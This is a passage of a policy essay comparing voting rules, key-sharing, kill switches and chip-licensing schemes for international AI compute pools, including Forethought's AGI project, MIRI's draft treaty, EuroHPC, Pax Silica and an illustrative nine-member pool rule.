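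Forethought intends the two-thirds rule to constrain the United States on the most important questions, but the rule would not do so at first. If only the founders vote, the United States has 52 of 67 votes, or nearly 78%, and can decide alone whether to release the weights. Assuming that the 10% for countries in good standing carries no votes, the United States would keep two-thirds of the votes until other countries had bought more than 11 of the 23 points on sale. If companies bought 12 of those points, countries could buy at most 11, and the United States would keep two-thirds for as long as the companies held theirs.

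The note's summary includes a condition that would close this gap by also requiring agreement from two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would then need five partners to release a model, and any four founders could block the release. The draft treaty's voting rule omits this condition, perhaps by mistake. Smaller founders should insist on it, because they would each hold less than 2% of the equity on average.

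Even with that condition, the United States could block every release. Its partners could veto a release they considered reckless, but they would have no assurance of getting the model.

### Keys and kill switches

The project's physical safeguards would distribute power very differently from its votes. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part. Any six founders could then decrypt them together. Every founder's leaders would also have access to kill switches in the data centres, half of which would be in the United States.

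| Action | What it takes | Can the US do it alone? | Can the others do it without the US? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | over half of the votes | yes | no |
| Major decision, draft treaty | two-thirds of the votes | yes, while only founders vote | no |
| Major decision, summary | two-thirds of the votes and six founders | no | no |
| Decrypting the weights | six founders | no | yes |
| Using a kill switch | one founder | yes | yes |

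On a board of nine, Intelsat's "all but three" rule would also require six members to agree. Forethought thus gives the smaller founders roughly the same power through keys that Intelsat gave its smaller investors through votes. However, founders who decrypted a model against an American veto would be breaking the treaty. They might do so if the United States had seized the project, which the encryption is meant to guard against, but they would be much less likely to do so if one of them had lost access in a trade dispute.

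The kill switches address the same danger, but they make it easier to cut off access. If one founder can use them alone, New Zealand or the United States could shut down a data centre that everyone depends on. The United States might also be able to shut down centres outside its territory, since the draft does not limit each government's switch to particular sites. Requiring three founders to act together would prevent a shutdown by one state and still let the others respond to an American takeover, but three governments would have to agree while the takeover was under way.

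The data centres outside the United States could also serve as a deposit to back US promises. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that the United States could keep chips in a country where it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States broke a promise not to threaten other states' survival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The same arrangement could back a promise to keep supplying a model. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and warn that a deposit that looks large today might mean little to a country that powerful AI had made much richer. The arrangement would also give the host an effective veto over US use of the chips there.

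### The case for an American majority

Forethought defends the 52% share as feasible. The most likely alternative to an international project is one that the United States dominates alone, through its companies or its government, so partners would gain even from limited influence. The United States would get money, foreign researchers and priority access to scarce chips. Its partners could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or build a rival project. Forethought argues that these threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would still control most decisions.

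The author thinks an agreement is more likely if American leaders expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. They would then accept much larger costs, and other countries would make more extreme threats. But the author thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as important in the way electricity was, and sharing the cost would then matter more.

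This is a good argument that the United States might join, but it depends on the proposal requiring very little of the country. The proposed arrangement resembles Intelsat's interim agreement of 1964, under which the American member had 61 votes and needed 12.5 more for important decisions. If voting countries held all the equity in the AGI project, the United States would need just under 15 more votes.

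The AGI treaty would be temporary too. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members won better terms when they negotiated their permanent arrangements, partly because everyone expected the American share to fall. The AGI treaty sets the American share at 52%, and by the time of those negotiations the United States may already have the technology it wanted from the project. The other founders would therefore be better off securing the six-founder condition before they contribute anything.

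### Chips that need permission to run

A voting rule could also be built into AI hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies a proposed device that would sit beside an AI chip, check what the chip is doing and block work that breaks agreed rules. Governments would update those rules through the device's software, so they would need a procedure for approving each update.

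In the basic version, a few major states or groups of states act as "approvers". Every approver must sign any new set of rules, so each can veto changes. To make sure that users install the latest version, the rules expire, for example after three months, and a chip whose rules have expired locks itself.

Without other safeguards, this would let any approver shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie describe a particularly dangerous case in which a state has secretly found a way around the device. That state could refuse every update and keep its own chips running while its rivals' chips locked.

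The proposed remedy is to require fewer signatures to extend the current rules than to adopt new ones. Suppose there are five approvers and an extension needs three signatures. One hostile state can still block new rules, but it can stop the chips only if two other approvers also refuse to sign the extension. In general, if an extension needs k of n signatures, n − k + 1 refusals block it.

Requiring only one signature would protect supply best, because all five approvers would have to refuse to stop it. But a state could then agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Chips could report which rules they are using, though a state might claim to have lost the chips it was hiding. A signing device that blocks conflicting approvals is another possibility, but it needs more research. Requiring a majority of signatures reduces the risk of secret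 extensions, but if there are only three approvers, any two can threaten to cut off the third by refusing to sign.

### Would major states give up a veto over chip rules?

Aarne and Petrie also consider a k-of-n vote for adopting new rules. States could have different numbers of votes, and any k of the n votes would be enough to adopt a rule. By the blocking test, a state would have a veto only if it had more than n − k votes. They write "at least *n-k*", which is one vote too few.

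They doubt that major states would accept this. A majority could write a rule that slowed only the chips or models one country relied on, perhaps because of a political quarrel or to make that country share its technology. A neutral rule is hard to define precisely enough for a chip to enforce. Major states would therefore bargain for enough votes to block changes. These states might accept fewer votes if they were very unsure which of them a majority would turn against, the same uncertainty that Buchanan and Tullock's model assumes.

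The doubt is convincing for new rules but much weaker for extensions. A state that lets others extend rules it has already signed faces no new restriction. It loses only the ability to block their access to chips, and the pool's members should want it to give that up.

A fallback ruleset would make losing a vote less serious. Instead of locking, a chip with expired rules would return to a permanent set of basic permissions. These might allow any work on small clusters of chips and the use of models that approvers had already found safe. Aarne and Petrie compare the fallback to a bill of rights, though they expect it to be too hard to build into early versions. Major states limited to the fallback would also be unable to develop frontier models, and they would probably not accept that for long.

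Another protection is a "ratchet", under which rules can only become more permissive. No later majority could then tighten the rules to exclude a member. But members also couldn't add a restriction after discovering a new danger.

Aarne and Petrie also give a reason to keep the veto. If advanced AI could threaten everyone, it may be reasonable to develop it only with the consent of every major power. They suggest limiting the veto to chips used for research and letting chips that serve existing models run on the fallback rules. A pool could do the same by letting member A block the training of a more dangerous model but not the use of the current one, although the current model would still become outdated.

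One proposal for switching off particular chips would require them to have operating licences, which any one of several major states could issue. If five states could issue them, all five would have to refuse before a member lost its computing power. None of the other AI proposals protects a member this well against a political cut-off, but a single friendly government could also keep a dangerous user's chips running.

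### MIRI's draft agreement

Vetoes make more sense in a treaty meant to prevent AI training than in one meant to share AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty to prevent training in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. The treaty would halt progress toward AI much smarter than people until researchers know how to build it safely. Co-author David Abecassis is a different person from Adrien Abecassis, who co-wrote the Oxford memo.

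An Executive Council would govern the treaty, initially with only the United States and China as members. It would decide by consensus, and nothing would change if the members disagreed. Each member could also veto decisions of the treaty's technical body.

The rules for a training run depend on how many arithmetic operations it uses. Runs below 10²² need no permission, and runs above 10²⁴ are banned. Runs in between need written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either can refuse or demand changes. If India wanted to train a medical model with 10²³ operations, the United States or China could stop it, and India would have no vote on the Council. The technical body could make approval the normal outcome for medical models, but either Council member could veto that too.

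The technical body may order a pause in a run already under way if the model shows worrying abilities, but its decisions are subject to the same vetoes, so the United States could apparently keep an American run going over Chinese objections. The head of the technical body can change the training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

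Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the Council can adapt quickly, but they think other powerful states might join. Under consensus, each new member would have a veto. The default of no training fits their view that a wrong approval could lead to human extinction. If a pool used the same rule for everyday computing time, either of two governments could cut off everyone else.

### EuroHPC's votes and computing time

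EuroHPC, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, already shares computing power among many countries, none of which dominates it. It buys supercomputers jointly and places them in EU member states. The EU's 2021 regulation gives the European Commission half of the votes on the Governing Board, as a single block. The participating countries divide the other half in ways that depend on the decision. The Board must try to reach consensus before it votes.

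| Decision in the 2021 rules | Support needed | Who can block alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for using the EU's share of computing time; ending a membership | the Commission and at least half of the countries, with equal votes | the Commission |
| Plans to buy machines; choice of host | the Commission and 55% of EU member states with 65% of their population | the Commission |
| Tenders for a machine, and its sale or closure | 75% of all votes, with the countries' half divided by what each paid toward that machine | the Commission, and any country with more than 25% of all votes |

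The Commission can therefore veto any of these decisions. A host country that pays for the other half of a machine can also veto decisions about buying or selling that machine. The Board counts absent members' votes in the total, so being absent has the same effect as voting no.

These vetoes threaten access much less than they would in Forethought's project because computing time is allocated automatically according to who paid. The EU's share of the time equals its share of the cost, up to half on the most powerful machines and 35% on mid-range ones. The host country, or group of host countries, gets the rest. If the Board deadlocked for a year, the host would keep its time on the existing machine, although the Board might fail to buy a new one.

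Access to the EU's share also mostly follows rules set in advance. Users qualify if they are in an EU member state or a country that has joined the relevant EU funding programmes. Reviewers then normally assess their projects. The Board votes on access for users from anywhere else, so only those users need the Commission's support.

The European Union also lets each participating country veto the use of its own contributions for research grants to applicants based there, but the country can't block the use of other countries' money. Countries that have left EuroHPC keep a vote on decisions about older machines they helped pay for. A similar rule in an AI pool would reassure members that they wouldn't immediately lose all influence over their investment if they left or lost their membership.

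EuroHPC's hosts must provide access under agreements governed by EU law, and the EU's Court of Justice can hear disputes. A host could still disconnect a machine before the court ruled, but it would be defying a court whose authority it already accepts. A wider pool that included the United States or Japan would lack this advantage, and would have to create a comparable court or rely on slower arbitration.

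*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) extended EuroHPC to "AI gigafactories", sites large enough to develop and run very large models. The regulation's preamble makes it voluntary for countries to offer EuroHPC spare computing time at their sites. A note from the Council of the European Union on the compromise text mentions adjusted voting rights for the gigafactories, so the 2021 majorities may not apply to them.

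### The bridge-power partnership

Abecassis and colleagues would apply pooling to frontier models. Their partnership would consist of "bridge powers", countries with strong research and some computing power, but not enough to keep up with the United States or China alone. The memo does not propose a voting rule to secure the access promised to these countries.

The memo gives only a few indications of what the rule might be. It calls for the partnership to decide quickly, avoid lengthy consensus processes and give its appointed leaders room to act under the supervision of member states. This suggests some form of majority voting. But a two-thirds majority rule would still let any country with more than a third of the votes block a decision, and the memo also doesn't specify how votes would be divided among members.

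Abecassis and colleagues point to CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a possible template for access. Members could contribute money, chips, data or people, and receive licences and access in proportion. This would work for computing time, as it does at EuroHPC. It is harder to apply to models, because a member that contributes a tenth of the resources can use a tenth of the computing time but has no use for a tenth of the weights. The partnership would need a separate rule entitling every member in good standing to the whole model, perhaps with limits on each member's usage.

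A group without a dominant supplier could more easily agree on such a rule. The memo forecast five European gigafactories with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If the five were equal and one host withdrew, 80% of their computing power would remain, compared with 60% if A left the nine-member pool. A member with a fifth of the votes would have a veto only if the threshold was above 80%.

Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their plan assumes continued access to advanced hardware, much of which American companies sell. The United States would be outside the partnership and have no vote, but American export law could still prevent the partnership from replacing its chips.

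### Pax Silica

Governments have so far agreed to much less than any of these proposals would require. Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and 25 had signed by August 2026. A separate AI Opportunity Statement, meant to expand access to AI and encourage its development, has 35 signatures.

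Pax Silica does not bind anyone to provide access. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes it as a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies. The AI declaration that countries signed in June 2026 covers regulation as well as access. Its signatories commit to favoring pro-growth policies over strict rules, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

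Membership gave partner countries little protection. The American order of 12 June 2026 cut off users in Britain, Japan and every other partner country six months after the initiative began. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reports that a State Department representative, asked about the order, said American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". The representative added that the coalition was built on that understanding. Partners therefore have no reason to assume that the coalition promises uninterrupted supply.

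### A combined rule for the nine-member pool

The illustrative rule below combines release criteria, an official's finding, a deadline and a capped vote to object. No government has proposed it, and its numbers would be open to negotiation.

1. A member qualifies for each quarter's computing time if it has paid its contribution and holds a valid security certificate.
2. The pool's director checks both conditions and publishes a finding within 30 days. If the director misses the deadline, a member that already has supply keeps it. A new applicant can take its case to the board.
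3. Supply starts ten days after a positive finding, or continues if it has already started, unless the members object.
4. An objection can stop supply at any time, but it needs 48 of 80 votes. Members have their usual votes, except that A may cast only 20 of its 40. The pool cancels the other 20. The member whose supply is at stake cannot vote, and anyone absent counts as not objecting.

The required share is 60% with or without the cap, which means 48 votes with it and 60 of 100 without it. Without the cap, A needs only two allies to cut off the 3-vote member, and the other seven members can't stop that member's misuse if A protects it. With the cap, A needs three allies, and the seven can reach 48 votes without A.

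Suppose A now tries everything it can to cut off the 3-vote member.

| A's move | Result |
|---|---|
| It votes against the quarterly release | The pool holds no such vote |
| It boycotts the board | Supply continues |
| It calls for an objection | The objection fails unless at least three others join |
| It makes an accusation the day before supply starts | Supply starts, unless the director finds urgent evidence and suspends the member for up to 14 days |
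| It persuades the auditor to delay | The director can't finish the check, and supply continues after the deadline |
| It opposes every candidate for director | The old director stays until 60 of the 100 ordinary votes appoint another |
| It proposes a security condition that only this member fails | The change needs 60 ordinary votes, so A needs two allies, and takes effect after a year |
| It orders the company running the data centre to close the account | Supply stops unless the pool has a site beyond A's reach |

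Of the weak points that voting rules can fix, the director is the weakest. If A persuades the director to reject the member's certificate, the member is cut off without a vote. The member should be able to appeal to the board and win with 41 of the 80 capped votes. The seven members other than A have 57 votes, so A would need allies with at least 17 of them, which means at least two members, to defeat the appeal. With uncapped votes and a threshold of 51, A could defeat it with only the 12-vote member's help.

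*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) offers limited evidence for having an independent investigator confirm accusations before a vote. In its test, several parties voted on changes to a shared model. A two-thirds majority passed a change that harmed the third party, while unanimity let a mistaken party block a useful correction. These conflicts were resolved when a veto stood only if an outside tester confirmed the disputed cases. But the simulated tester always knew the truth, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work with a real investigator who might make mistakes or come under pressure.

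A would want something in return for accepting the cap, because the cap would let six of the other eight members cut A off, while the uncapped rule requires all eight to agree. A might ask to keep all 40 votes on budgets and new chips, and to receive a guaranteed minimum of computing time in return for its contribution. The others would give up little by granting the guaranteed minimum, since A could probably use its own chips anyway.

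Model weights need more cautious rules, because the pool can't reliably take them back after a mistake. The director should have to make a positive finding before the pool releases each new model, even if that takes longer than 30 days. The pool could also allow 60 days for objections and let only 40 of the 80 capped votes block a release. A would then need two allies to block it, including the 12-vote member.

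Control of the keys would have to match the voting rules. If A held the only key, it could keep a model locked even after its objection had failed. The pool could give each member one part of the key and let any five parts unlock the weights. A would then need four allies to withhold them. But any five members could also unlock a model that the director had not cleared, even the five smallest, which together hold 29 of the pool's 100 ordinary votes. Requiring six parts would make this harder, but A would then need only three allies to keep an approved model locked.
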